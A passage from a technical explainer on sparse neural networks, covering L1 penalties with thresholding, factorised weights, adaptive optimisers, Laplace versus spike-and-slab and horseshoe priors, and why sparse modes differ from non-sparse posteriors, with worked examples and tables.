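The simplest remedy is to train with an L1 penalty and then set every weight whose magnitude is below some cut-off to zero. Kolb and colleagues describe this combination as ubiquitous in work on sparse networks. But the cut-off has to separate weights that oscillate around zero from small, useful ones. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.01 would remove the oscillating weight at some steps but not at others. A cut-off of 0.1 would always remove it, but would also remove a weight whose correct value under the penalty is 0.08. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training helps because it shrinks the oscillation without moving the useful weights.

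Kolb and colleagues tested whether the oscillation does lasting damage by training a small fully connected network, LeNet-300-100, on Fashion-MNIST with 100 different penalty strengths. They compared plain L1 with a factorised version that has the same minima, pruning the smallest weights from both after training. At 80% test accuracy, the plain L1 network still needed twice as many weights as the factorised one. Choosing a better cut-off therefore did not make up for the training procedure.

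### Training the factors of each weight

The factorised version writes each weight as $w = uv$ and applies ordinary weight decay to $u$ and $v$. The objective has no kink, so gradient descent can follow it smoothly. With equal factors, $z = 0.3$, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies both factors by

$$1 - 0.1\,(w + 0.2)$$

Near zero the product therefore shrinks by about 4% per step without changing sign. From 0.05 it falls to about 0.0007 after 100 steps.

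The product never reaches exactly zero, so a cut-off is still necessary. After training, Kolb and colleagues multiply the factors and set any weight smaller than $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ to zero, about the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The weight in the example falls below this cut-off after a little over 300 steps. Because the decline is exponential, the weight would reach a cut-off ten times higher only about 57 steps sooner, so the choice of cut-off matters much less than it does for an oscillating weight.

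Kolb and colleagues extended the method from two factors to three or more, which gives the penalties with powers below 1. They tested it on image classifiers, from small LeNets to the larger VGG and ResNet networks, and compared it with methods that delete weights directly. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights after training, and SynFlow determines which connections to keep before training starts. The table gives test accuracy in percent for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST. The full network scored 90.4%.

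| Weights at zero | Two factors | Three factors | Four factors | Magnitude pruning | SynFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| 98% | 89.8 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| 99.5% | 34.7 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 10.0 | 78.7 |

The methods hardly differ at 90% sparsity. At 99.5%, magnitude pruning leaves the network no more accurate than random guessing among the ten classes, and the two-factor result varies enormously between runs. Using three or four factors preserves much more accuracy. Kolb and colleagues found that in larger networks, magnitude pruning at such extreme sparsity can remove entire layers, which cuts off the signal.

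The advantage of factorisation over magnitude pruning depends on the problem. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, factorisation with two factors stayed within five percentage points of the full network's accuracy while keeping only one weight in 484, whereas magnitude pruning needed one in 37. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest data set in the comparison, both methods needed one weight in 60, and using three factors reduced this to one in 67. On MNIST at 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning of LeNet-300-100 was slightly more accurate than any of the factorised networks.

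Factorised networks need a different initialisation. Suppose a layer's weights would normally start with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each of four factors starts with that standard deviation, their product has a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the signal shrinks towards zero as it passes through the layers. Kolb and colleagues first widen the factors' distribution so that the product has the usual variance, which here means a standard deviation of 0.56 per factor. But the product of four Gaussians is still so concentrated near zero that many weights start almost at zero and stay there. They therefore redraw any factor that is too small or too large. Biases, which usually start at zero, must start at nonzero values here, because a product whose factors are all zero has no gradient with respect to any of them.

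Kolb and colleagues also advise starting with a learning rate just below the level at which training becomes unstable, then reducing it gradually. For LeNet-300-100 with four factors, a low learning rate produced a network that was not sparse but generalised as well as one that was 99.4% sparse. Part of the reason is that training at a low rate takes many more steps to shrink weights. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.001 would require more than 30,000 steps instead of 300. They also suspect that the larger random fluctuations at high learning rates drive factors to zero. Keeping the rate high throughout training produced sparsity in a ResNet-18, but poor accuracy on new images. Using more than four factors made training less stable without making the networks sparser.

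Schindler and colleagues had seen a version of this effect with their shared multipliers. Weight decay on the multipliers separated important groups of weights from unimportant ones more clearly than an L1 penalty did. They acknowledged that this might seem counterintuitive, but they also applied weight decay to the weights inside each group. The multiplier and the group's weights form a product, so decay on both acts like an L1 penalty on the size of the group.

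### How an adaptive learning rate changes the penalty

Many networks train with a separate learning rate for each weight, which can change the prior that the training corresponds to. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect for a method that writes each weight as $w = y^K$, with $K$ odd, which is like having $K$ equal factors, and applies weight decay to $y$.

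Without an adaptive rate, the gradient with respect to $y$ contains the factor $y^{K-1}$, which almost vanishes near zero, so a weight that starts with the wrong sign gets stuck there. In their example the loss is $(w-1)^2$ and $y$ starts at −1. With any fixed learning rate below 1/4, $y$ never comes within a distance of 1 of the correct value. Xu and colleagues rescale the learning rate so that, in the simplest version, the step becomes

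$$y \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,y - \eta\,y^{M} E'(w)$$

where $E'(w)$ is the slope of the misfit and $M$ is a setting between 0 and $K-1$. A nonzero weight stops moving when the two terms balance, which happens when $-E'(w) = \lambda y^{1-M}$. Since $y = w^{1/K}$, the right-hand side is the slope of a penalty proportional to $|w|^{1+(1-M)/K}$. For $K = 9$, the weight decay stays the same in every row below, and only the learning rate changes:

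| $M$ | Power of $\lvert w\rvert$ in the penalty |
|---|---|
| 8 (no rescaling) | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 0 (full rescaling) | 1.11 |

Full rescaling solves the problem of stuck weights, but it raises the power above 1, where a penalty no longer produces exact zeros. Consistent with this, adding weight decay when training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 made little difference to how far the network could be compressed with $M = 0$, but a substantial difference with $M = 2$. Xu and colleagues also prove that factorising without weight decay is not enough, because gradient descent leaves weights that don't affect the loss at their starting values, whereas weight decay takes them to zero.

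The proof assumes a smooth, bounded loss, and in the experiments Xu and colleagues still used preset thresholds to set small weights to zero before counting the weights that remained. When they combined their method with AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.6% with one weight in 52 remaining, 90.3% with one in 122, and 82.3% with one in 158.

The effect of an adaptive optimiser on a plain L1 penalty depends on whether the penalty is part of the loss. Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's gradient by $s_j$, a running measure of that gradient's typical size. If the L1 term is in the loss, Adam divides the slopes of the misfit and the penalty by the same number. The slopes still balance when the sensitivity equals $\lambda_1$, so the minima stay in the same place, but the weights approach them at a different speed. A weight with no effect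 on the fit has a gradient of size $\lambda_1$, which Adam divides by $s_j = \lambda_1$, so the weight moves towards zero by about $\eta$ per step however strong the penalty is.

AdamW applies weight decay separately, after the division. If we treat an L1 penalty the same way, the step for a nonzero weight is

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{g_j}{s_j} - \eta\lambda_1\operatorname{sign}(w_j)$$

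where $g_j$ is the slope of the misfit. The terms now balance when the sensitivity equals $\lambda_1 s_j$, so each weight has its own penalty strength. Suppose that $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and that two weights both have a sensitivity of 0.3 at zero. If batch-to-batch noise keeps $s_j$ near 0.1 for the first weight and near 2 for the second, their thresholds are 0.05 and 1. The first weight grows and the second stays at zero, whereas an L1 term inside the loss would have kept both at zero.

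By the same reasoning, weight decay in AdamW corresponds to a Gaussian prior with precision proportional to $\lambda_2 s_j$. In the example, the prior for the first weight is about 4.5 times as wide as that for the second. Since $s_j$ depends on the training data, this is not strictly a prior. To keep the original L1 penalty in proximal training with Adam, the threshold for each weight has to be $\eta\lambda_1/s_j$.

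### Sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style language models on Python code, making the models sparse so that they would be easier to understand. After every AdamW step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero, rather than using an L1 penalty. The fraction they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

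Unlike soft thresholding, this does not shrink the remaining weights, though AdamW's ordinary weight decay still does. Zeros are not permanent, because the optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights and moves each one away from zero at the next step. A weight then stays nonzero only if that step makes it larger than weights that would otherwise have been kept. This is difficult, and Gao and colleagues think their method explores the possible sets of connections less efficiently than it could. Many neurons also went dead, even though the researchers usually kept at least four nonzero weights for each one.

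To measure the benefit, they looked for the smallest part of each network that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with a similar training loss. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses one of these models and finds that a substantial fraction of its nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

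These language models therefore do not use L1. The results for factorised penalties come from image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues leave language models to future work. Whether an L1-type penalty would do as well there as keeping the largest weights is an open question.

### How much of the sparsity comes from the prior

With weight decay alone, almost all the individual zeros come from the cut-off, because a Gaussian prior by itself can remove whole units but not single connections. Such networks can still be very sparse, so a high proportion of zeros is poor evidence that a network was trained with a Laplace prior. For LeNet-300-100 on Fashion-MNIST, magnitude pruning, which needs no L1 penalty, kept one weight in 156 while staying within five percentage points of full accuracy, compared with one in 141 for the two-factor version of L1.

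When the loss includes an L1 penalty, we can check each zero by computing the weight's sensitivity over the whole training set. If the sensitivity exceeds $\lambda_1$, the cut-off or the optimiser zeroed a weight that the penalty alone would have left nonzero. Even when the zeros pass this check, the prior does not uniquely determine them, because another run may reach a different local minimum with different zeros.

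The number of zeros also depends heavily on the optimiser, as the comparison of plain and factorised L1 shows. Even factorised training leaves some removable weights. When Kolb and colleagues pruned a two-factor ResNet-18 further and retrained it for 50 epochs, some of the resulting networks were up to three times sparser at about the same accuracy.

Sometimes the researcher chooses the amount of sparsity in advance. Shen and colleagues repeatedly adjust each layer's L1 strength until the layer has a prescribed number of zeros. The Laplace prior helps determine which weights survive, but its width is chosen to meet the target rather than to express a belief about the weights. Gao and colleagues fix the number of nonzero weights directly, so the data and the optimiser can affect only which weights are nonzero.

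## Sparse best estimates and posteriors that are not sparse

An L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero in the MAP estimate, but networks drawn from the full posterior under the corresponding Laplace prior have no weights at exactly zero.

### One weight under a Laplace prior

Under a Laplace prior, the probability that a weight lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero is $1-e^{-\lambda_1\varepsilon}$. This tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so the prior probability that $w = 0$ is zero. The posterior probability is also zero, because multiplying the prior by the likelihood cannot give positive probability to a value that had none.

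Take the one-weight problem again with $z = 0.3$, unit noise and $\lambda_1 = 0.5$. The posterior is

$$p(w\mid z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.3)^2 - 0.5|w|\right)$$

For positive $w$, this is the right-hand tail of a Gaussian centred at −0.2, and for negative $w$, the left-hand tail of one centred at 0.8. The two pieces meet in a peak at zero, which is the mode. The positive piece has 59.54% of the probability and an average of 0.7294, and the negative piece has the rest and an average of −0.5674. The posterior mean is therefore

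$$0.5954 \times 0.7294 - 0.4046 \times 0.5674 \approx 0.205$$

The posterior's standard deviation is 0.83. A sample from it has about an 11% chance of being within 0.1 of zero and a 1.1% chance of being within 0.01, but no chance of being exactly zero.

| $z$ | Posterior mode | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.505 |

The mode and the mean nearly agree when the data clearly favour a nonzero weight. Below the threshold, the mode is zero for every $z$, while the mean still changes with $z$.

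### Ten signals among 10,000 weights

The gap between 0 and 0.205 is small compared with the noise for one weight, but such gaps add up over thousands of weights. *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) proves that these gaps can make the full posterior much worse than its mode.

Their theorem concerns $n$ separate copies of the one-weight problem, each with a single observation and unit noise. If only $s$ of the true weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error, summed over all the weights, is roughly of order $s\log n$. The lasso comes close to this when $\lambda_1$ is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Castillo and colleagues then consider the full posterior when every true weight is zero. Provided that $\sqrt{n}/\lambda_1$ grows without limit, there is a constant $\delta > 0$ for which

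$$\mathbb{E}\left[P\!\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert \le \delta\sqrt{n}\,\min(1/\lambda_1,\,1)\;\middle|\;D\right)\right] \to 0$$

So the posterior puts almost no probability within a distance of order $\sqrt{n}/\lambda_1$ of the true weights. When $\lambda_1$ is set as is usual for the lasso, that distance is far larger than $\sqrt{s\log n}$ unless a substantial share of the weights are nonzero.

Suppose that $n = 10{,}000$ and that 10 of the true weights are large and the rest are zero. Then $\lambda_1 = \sqrt{2\log n} \approx 4.29$ and $s \log n \approx 92$. The table gives the expected squared error for three ways of using the same posterior.

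| Estimate | From 9,990 null weights | From 10 signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mode | 0.02 | 194 | 194 |
| Posterior mean | 94 | 194 | 288 |
| One posterior sample | 1,059 | 204 | 1,263 |

At the mode, nearly all the null weights are zero, because noise rarely exceeds 4.29. But the posterior for a null weight has a width of order $1/\lambda_1$. A typical sampled value is about 0.33, almost the same as under the prior, because a weight of 0.33 can hardly be distinguished from zero using one observation with unit noise. Each of the 9,990 null weights contributes only about 0.106 to the squared error, but together they contribute about 1,060.

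Increasing $\lambda_1$ would narrow that spread but also pull the signals further from their true values. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) restates the result and notes that the lower bound stops being a problem only once $\lambda_1$ reaches about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, and at that value the posterior can no longer recover the nonzero weights at the best rate. In the example that value is 33, so the prior would pull even a signal of 40 noise standard deviations down to about 7.

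The error bars are poor even at $\lambda_1 = 4.29$. For a large signal, the posterior is close to a Gaussian of unit width centred 4.29 below the observed value, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true weight only about 1% of the time. This supports the authors' judgement that the full posterior is "useless for uncertainty quantification". They attribute the lasso's success to the geometry of the mode, not to the lasso's Bayesian interpretation.

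The theorem does not cover neural networks, or even regression with correlated inputs. Song and Liang (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression*, report a related failure in regression with at least as many inputs as examples, where the Laplace posterior does not concentrate around the true coefficients when we measure error as the sum of absolute differences. Part of the reason also applies to networks. If the data provide no information about a weight, its posterior is the same as its prior. With $\lambda_1 = 7.07$, the MAP estimate of such a weight is zero, but its posterior samples have a standard deviation of 0.2.

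### Draws from a Laplace prior are not nearly sparse

A continuous prior could still favour nearly sparse networks, with a few large weights and many negligible ones. A Laplace prior with independent weights does not do this. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, call a distribution compressible if a long list of independent draws from it stays almost the same when we keep the largest few and set the others to zero. For Laplace draws, if we keep the largest fraction $\kappa$, the share of the total sum of squares that we lose approaches

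$$1 - \kappa\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^2\right)$$

The scale $\lambda_1$ does not appear, so a stronger penalty makes the draws smaller but no closer to sparse. The table compares this loss with the loss for a Gaussian.

| Draws kept | Loss, Laplace | Loss, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 40% | 56% |
| 1% | 84% | 92% |

Laplace draws are therefore only somewhat more compressible than Gaussian ones. Gribonval and colleagues show that compressibility depends mainly on the tails of the density, not on whether it has a sharp peak at zero. If the variance is infinite, as for a Cauchy density, the loss goes to zero for any fixed fraction of draws kept, because a few very large draws make up most of the sum.

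As a result, the MAP estimate under the correct prior can be less accurate than the MAP estimate under a wrong one. Suppose we draw a long vector from a Laplace distribution and observe fewer random linear measurements of it than it has entries, without noise. Among the vectors that match the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is the MAP estimate under the correct Laplace prior, and the one with the smallest sum of squares is the MAP estimate under an incorrect Gaussian prior. Gribonval and colleagues prove that the Gaussian estimate is closer to the true vector when the number of measurements is below about 15% of the number of entries. At 10%, its squared error is 90% of the vector's squared norm. A sparse estimator given the positions of the largest entries would still have an error of about 93%.

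L1 methods nevertheless work well on real images. Gribonval and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's kink at zero and, separately, to image coefficients having much heavier tails than a Laplace density. They found that a density with infinite variance fitted the sorted coefficients of photographs well at several resolutions.

### A penalty as a posterior mean

A penalised estimate is the posterior mode under the matching prior, but it can also be the posterior mean under a different one.

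With one weight and unit Gaussian noise, let $m(z)$ be the posterior mean under any prior that does not fix the weight in advance. Its slope with respect to $z$ equals the posterior variance, so $m$ always increases, and each value $w$ that the mean can take comes from exactly one observation, $z(w)$. Now define a penalty $P$ with slope

$$P'(w) = z(w) - w$$

The slope of $\frac{1}{2}(w-z)^2 + P(w)$ is then $z(w) - z$. It is negative for $w < m(z)$ and positive for $w > m(z)$, so the posterior mean $m(z)$ minimises this penalised squared error.

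For the Laplace prior with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the values in the first table give this new penalty a slope of about 0.095 at $w = 0.205$, 0.24 at $w = 0.559$ and 0.495 at $w = 2.505$. So the penalty is close to L2 for small weights and close to L1 for large ones, with no kink at zero. Anyone who took $e^{-P}$ for the user's prior would think that prior had a rounded top, when it actually has a sharp peak.

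Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, give the general result for any number of weights observed with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, and extend it to some other kinds of noise. The two readings of the penalty lead to the same prior only when that prior is Gaussian. Soft thresholding cannot be a posterior mean in this setting, because it maps a range of observations to zero and a posterior mean never maps two different observations to the same value. But Gribonval and Nikolova point out that when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, the L1 estimate can approximate the posterior mean under a heavy-tailed prior well.

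Using an L1 penalty is therefore weak evidence of what the user believes about the weights. In the 10,000-weight example, the prior with $\lambda_1 = 4.29$ implies a chance of about 5 in a million that at least one weight is larger than 5 in absolute value. Someone searching for signals that large would still be right to use that penalty and take the posterior mode as the estimate.

Cosmologists have disputed this point. Some researchers used an L1 penalty to fill in missing parts of maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Critics objected that the penalty assumes Laplace-distributed coefficients, whereas under standard theory they are Gaussian. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2018) reply in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* that the method only needs the coefficients, sorted by size, to shrink quickly, as they do in the measured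 map. They add that, under suitable conditions, an L1 method perfectly recovers an exactly sparse signal from a few measurements, even though a Laplace prior gives such signals zero probability.

Starck and colleagues add that MAP estimates do not follow the prior distribution, even when the prior is correct. If the true weights come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, the estimates $z/2$ have variance 0.5. If the weights instead come from a Laplace distribution with $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, about 17% of the MAP estimates are exactly zero, although none of the true weights is zero. We therefore cannot use the number of zeros in a trained network to infer how many weights were zero in the process the prior describes.

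### When the mode is the better summary

The mode can still be a useful estimate. In the 10,000-weight example, it had a lower error than the mean or the samples. It also sets some weights to exactly zero, which the mean and the samples do not, and someone who needs a network small enough to run on a phone needs those zeros.

The usual Bayesian objection to the mode is that it minimises no sensible expected loss. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, but the only standard justification for the mode is a loss that treats all errors as equally bad, however small. Gribonval and Nikolova cite a result that partly answers this. For a convex, differentiable penalty in a linear model with Gaussian noise, the mode minimises an expected loss that combines the squared prediction error with a measure of distance built from the penalty. This covers a slightly smoothed L1 penalty, but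 not L1 itself, which has no derivative at zero. The answer is not fully satisfying, as they acknowledge, because the loss depends on the prior, and what we want from an estimate should not depend on what we believe about the weights.

The argument against using the posterior mean is stronger when the posterior has several peaks. Gribonval and Nikolova give the example of phase unwrapping, a signal processing problem in which every peak gives an acceptable answer but their average does not. Neural networks have the same problem. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit leaves the function unchanged, so under a Laplace or Gaussian prior centred on zero, the exact posterior mean of each of those weights is zero. A network built from those means would ignore its inputs. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior avoids this, because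 networks that differ only by such a reversal make the same predictions.

### Judging the posterior by its predictions

Individual weights in a network have no meaning of their own, so it may be fairer to judge a posterior by how good its probabilities are for new data than by its distance from the true weights. Averaging over a posterior has an advantage by this measure. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression* (Ročková, 2024) cites Aitchison's result that, for Gaussian data, averaging over a flat-prior posterior predicts better than plugging in the single best-fitting value.

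But Ročková proves that the Laplace prior fails this test too in the many-weights problem. The task is to give a probability distribution for a second set of observations, scored by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far it is from the true distribution. The same conflict over $\lambda_1$ appears. With 10,000 weights, 10 signals and equal noise in both sets of observations, her rates imply, ignoring constants, that $\lambda_1$ must be around 400 for the null weights and no more than about 2 for the signals.

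In that problem each weight affects its own observation, so predicting well requires estimating every weight well. In a network, many different settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions, so a posterior can still predict well even if its samples are not sparse. Ročková's result doesn't rule that out, and experiments have to determine case by case whether it happens.

### Setting small sampled weights to zero

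Another response is to draw samples that contain no zeros, then set every weight whose magnitude is below a cut-off to zero. The share of samples in which a weight stays nonzero then measures confidence, under this procedure, that the weight matters.

Song and Liang prove that this can work in regression. As the data grow, nearly all the thresholded samples have exactly the right set of nonzero coefficients, provided that the true coefficients are large enough and the prior meets two main conditions. It must put all but a tiny share of its probability in a very narrow interval around zero, while still giving reasonable density to coefficients as large as the true ones. A Laplace prior cannot do both. With 1,000 inputs, 200 examples and 5 true effects, the interval extends about 0.0004 on each side of zero (again ignoring constants), and concentrating a Laplace prior there takes a $\lambda_1$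 above 16,000. The log density at a coefficient of 1 would then be around −16,000, far below the roughly −7 that the theorem allows. Priors with a separate spike at zero can meet both conditions.

Cordero Encinar, Crucinio and Akyildiz (2024), in *Proximal Interacting Particle Langevin Algorithms*, tried thresholding on Bayesian neural networks with 40 tanh hidden units, trained to tell handwritten 4s from 9s on 1,000 MNIST images. They learned the width of the prior from the data, and drew 100 sets of weights under a Laplace prior and 100 under a Gaussian one. They tried both thresholding each set and thresholding the average of the sets. The last column is the average log probability of the correct label, where values closer to zero are better.

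| Prior | Thresholding applied to | Cut-off, layers 1 and 2 | Zeros, layers 1 and 2 | Test error | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | each sample | 1 and 1 | 56% and 35% | 1.5% | −0.07 |
| Gaussian | each sample | 7 and 4 | 56% and 35% | 2.0% | −0.11 |
| Gaussian | each sample | 1 and 1 | 8.6% and 7.1% | 1.5% | −0.10 |
| Laplace | averaged weights | 0.2 and 0.2 | 74% and 48% | 7.0% | −0.23 |
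| Gaussian | averaged weights | 0.5 and 1.1 | 74% and 48% | 15% | −0.74 |
| Gaussian | averaged weights | 0.2 and 0.2 | 16% and 15% | 16% | −0.78 |

A cut-off of 1 removes 56% of the first-layer weights from the Laplace samples but only 8.6% from the Gaussian samples. Much of this gap may arise because the Laplace samples have smaller weights overall. A fairer comparison matches the number of zeros, and gives an error of 1.5% for the Laplace samples and 2.0% for the Gaussian samples. This difference is weak evidence for the Laplace prior, because the errors of most methods varied by nearly a percentage point in the main experiment on these images. The log probabilities also slightly favour the Laplace prior.

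Averaging the weights increased the error far more than thresholding them did. The averaged Gaussian network had an error of 16% with few of its weights removed, while separately thresholded Gaussian samples had an error of 2.0% with more than half removed. We would expect this if different samples represent similar functions with different arrangements of signs and units.

The sampled weights depended on the sampler as well as the prior. One sampler in the study ignored the kink in the Laplace density, and its first-layer weights had a standard deviation of 11.7, compared with 2.3 for the proximal sampler that produced the Laplace rows in the table. Their test errors were almost identical, at about 2%. Another proximal sampler ends each step with an operation like soft thresholding, so it can return weights that are exactly zero. Those zeros result from the finite step size, since the posterior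 being approximated gives no probability to weights of exactly zero.

### The mode depends on how we write the weights

A probability does not depend on the coordinates we use. If a weight has a 59.5% chance of being positive, its cube root has the same chance. But a density measures probability per unit of length, so stretching the scale in some places and compressing it in others can move the density's peak.

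Write the weight in the first example as $w = y^3$. The posterior density of $y$ is the density of $w$ multiplied by $3y^2$, the rate at which $w$ changes with $y$, so its negative logarithm is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y^3-z)^2 + \lambda_1|y|^3 - 2\log|y| + \text{constant}$$

The last logarithm makes the density zero at $y = 0$. With $z = 0.3$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, the mode is now at $y \approx 0.90$, which corresponds to $w \approx 0.72$ instead of 0. The chance that $w$ lies within 0.1 of zero is still 11%.

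Changing coordinates can also make the mode zero. If we use $y = w^3$ instead, the density of $y$ is infinite at zero, so the mode is there whatever the data, even under a Gaussian prior. Gribonval and Nikolova find this dependence on coordinates a more convincing objection to the mode than the argument that its estimates do not follow the prior.

If a programmer replaces $w$ with $y^3$ in the loss and the L1 penalty, the best weight is still zero, because the program does not add the $-2\log|y|$ term that comes from transforming the density. But that solution is not the mode of the posterior over $y$. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior only if we measure the density in terms of $w$.

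To interpret a regulariser as a belief, we therefore need to know which quantities its user had beliefs about. A Gaussian prior on 1,000 weights has its highest density where every weight is zero, but its distribution over the weight vector's length peaks far from zero, in the thin shell described earlier. Only the first description sounds like a belief that the weights are small. Someone who uses the whole posterior is committed to both descriptions, while someone who only minimises a penalised loss is committed to neither and can justify the penalty by how well the trained network performs.

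## Priors that place probability at or near zero

No amount of data can put exact zeros into the posterior under a Laplace prior, because the prior gives them no probability. The direct remedy is to mix a point mass at zero with a continuous density for the nonzero weights. Statisticians call the mixture a spike-and-slab prior:

$$p(w) = (1-\theta)\,\delta_0(w) + \theta\,\mathcal{N}(w;\,0,\,s^2)$$

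The spike $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on $w = 0$. The slab is a density for nonzero weights, here a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The prior inclusion probability $\theta$ is the chance that the weight is nonzero.

### One weight with a spike at zero

Take the one-weight problem with unit noise. If the weight is zero, the observation $z$ is pure noise with variance 1. If the weight comes from the slab, $z$ is the weight plus noise, with variance $1+s^2$. Comparing the two densities at $z$ gives the posterior odds of an exact zero:

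$$\frac{P(w=0\mid z)}{P(w\neq 0\mid z)} = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right)$$

With $\theta = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the odds that the weight is exactly zero are $\sqrt{2}\,e^{-z^2/4}$. For $z = 0.3$ the odds are 1.38, a probability of 58%. For $z = 3$ they are 0.149, a probability of 13%. Even at $z = 0$ the probability is only 59%, because a small nonzero weight would produce much the same observation.

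The two probabilities depend heavily on $\theta$, and lowering it to 0.1 raises them to 93% and 57%. A very wide slab also makes zeros more probable. With $\theta = 0.5$, setting $s = 100$ raises the probability of a zero at $z = 3$ from 13% to 53%, because the slab then spreads most of its probability over values far larger than 3.

The conversion from prior to penalty breaks down here, since a point mass has no density to take the logarithm of. If we treat the choice between spike and slab as a separate unknown and maximise over it as well, each nonzero weight costs

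$$\log\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} + \log\!\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right) + \frac{w^2}{2s^2}$$

This is a fixed penalty for each nonzero weight plus an L2 penalty. The fixed penalty comes from comparing a probability with a density, so it depends on the units of the weight. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$ it is −0.69, which favors nonzero weights. Posterior probabilities don't depend on the units, which is a good reason to use the whole posterior with this prior.

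### Gaussians with a random scale

In a network with 700 weights, a spike-and-slab prior allows $2^{700}$ patterns of zeros, more than $10^{210}$. Many researchers therefore use continuous priors that behave somewhat like a spike and slab. Most of these priors are Gaussians whose scale is itself random. A small scale acts as the spike and a large one as the slab.

As mentioned earlier, a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed variance $V$ is a Laplace prior. To check this, let $V$ have mean $2/\lambda_1^2$. For a fixed $V$, the average of $\cos(tw)$ is $e^{-t^2V/2}$, and averaging this over $V$ gives

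$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t^2V/2}\;\tfrac{\lambda_1^2}{2}\,e^{-\lambda_1^2V/2}\,dV = \frac{\lambda_1^2}{\lambda_1^2+t^2}$$

That is the average of $\cos(tw)$ under a Laplace density of strength $\lambda_1$. The averages for all $t$ together determine a symmetric distribution, so the two priors are the same.

The horseshoe prior instead puts a half-Cauchy distribution on the standard deviation $\tau$, with density $\frac{2}{\pi(1+\tau^2)}$ for positive $\tau$. Integrating over $\tau$ gives a density for $w$ that grows without limit as $w$ approaches zero, like $-0.25\log|w|$, and falls only like $0.25/w^2$ for large $|w|$. The Laplace density has much lighter tails because the exponential distribution rarely produces a large variance.

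The table compares four priors, each with its scale set to 1. The last three columns give the posterior mean in the one-weight problem.

| Prior | Chance within 0.01 of zero | Chance beyond ±10 | $z=0.3$ | $z=3$ | $z=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.8% | about $10^{-23}$ | 0.15 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Laplace | 1.0% | 0.005% | 0.14 | 2.03 | 9.00 |
| Horseshoe | 2.9% | 5% | 0.10 | 2.21 | 9.80 |
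| Spike and slab, $\theta=0.5$ | 50.4% | about $10^{-23}$ | 0.06 | 1.31 | 5.00 |

The horseshoe shrinks the small observation more than the Laplace prior does, and the large one less. The spike and slab shrinks small values the most, but its Gaussian slab halves large ones. A wider slab would reduce that shrinkage but treat more of the moderate-sized weights as zero.

The horseshoe prior's density is infinite at zero, but it gives no probability to weights being exactly zero. Its heavy tails can also be a problem in small data sets, where weights that escape shrinkage may grow very large. The regularised horseshoe multiplies the conditional Gaussian by a second Gaussian with standard deviation $c$, much as the elastic net multiplies a Laplace density by a Gaussian. With $c = 2$, a conditional standard deviation of 0.1 hardly changes, while one of 100 falls to just under 2.

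### One scale for a whole unit

A separate scale for each weight encourages individual weights to be small. If all the weights into a hidden unit share one scale, a small value of that scale shrinks them together and effectively switches the unit off. Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, used this to choose the number of hidden units. Each unit has its own half-Cauchy scale $\tau_k$, and all the units in a layer share another, $\upsilon$:

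$$\mathbf{w}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\;\tau_k^2\upsilon^2 I)$$

The layer's scale pulls the weights of every unit towards zero, but a large $\tau_k$ allows a useful unit to keep large weights. How much a unit shrinks also depends on the distribution placed on the scale its weights share. A suitable gamma distribution on the shared variance would give a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert)$, which corresponds to the group lasso penalty and shrinks large units by a constant amount.

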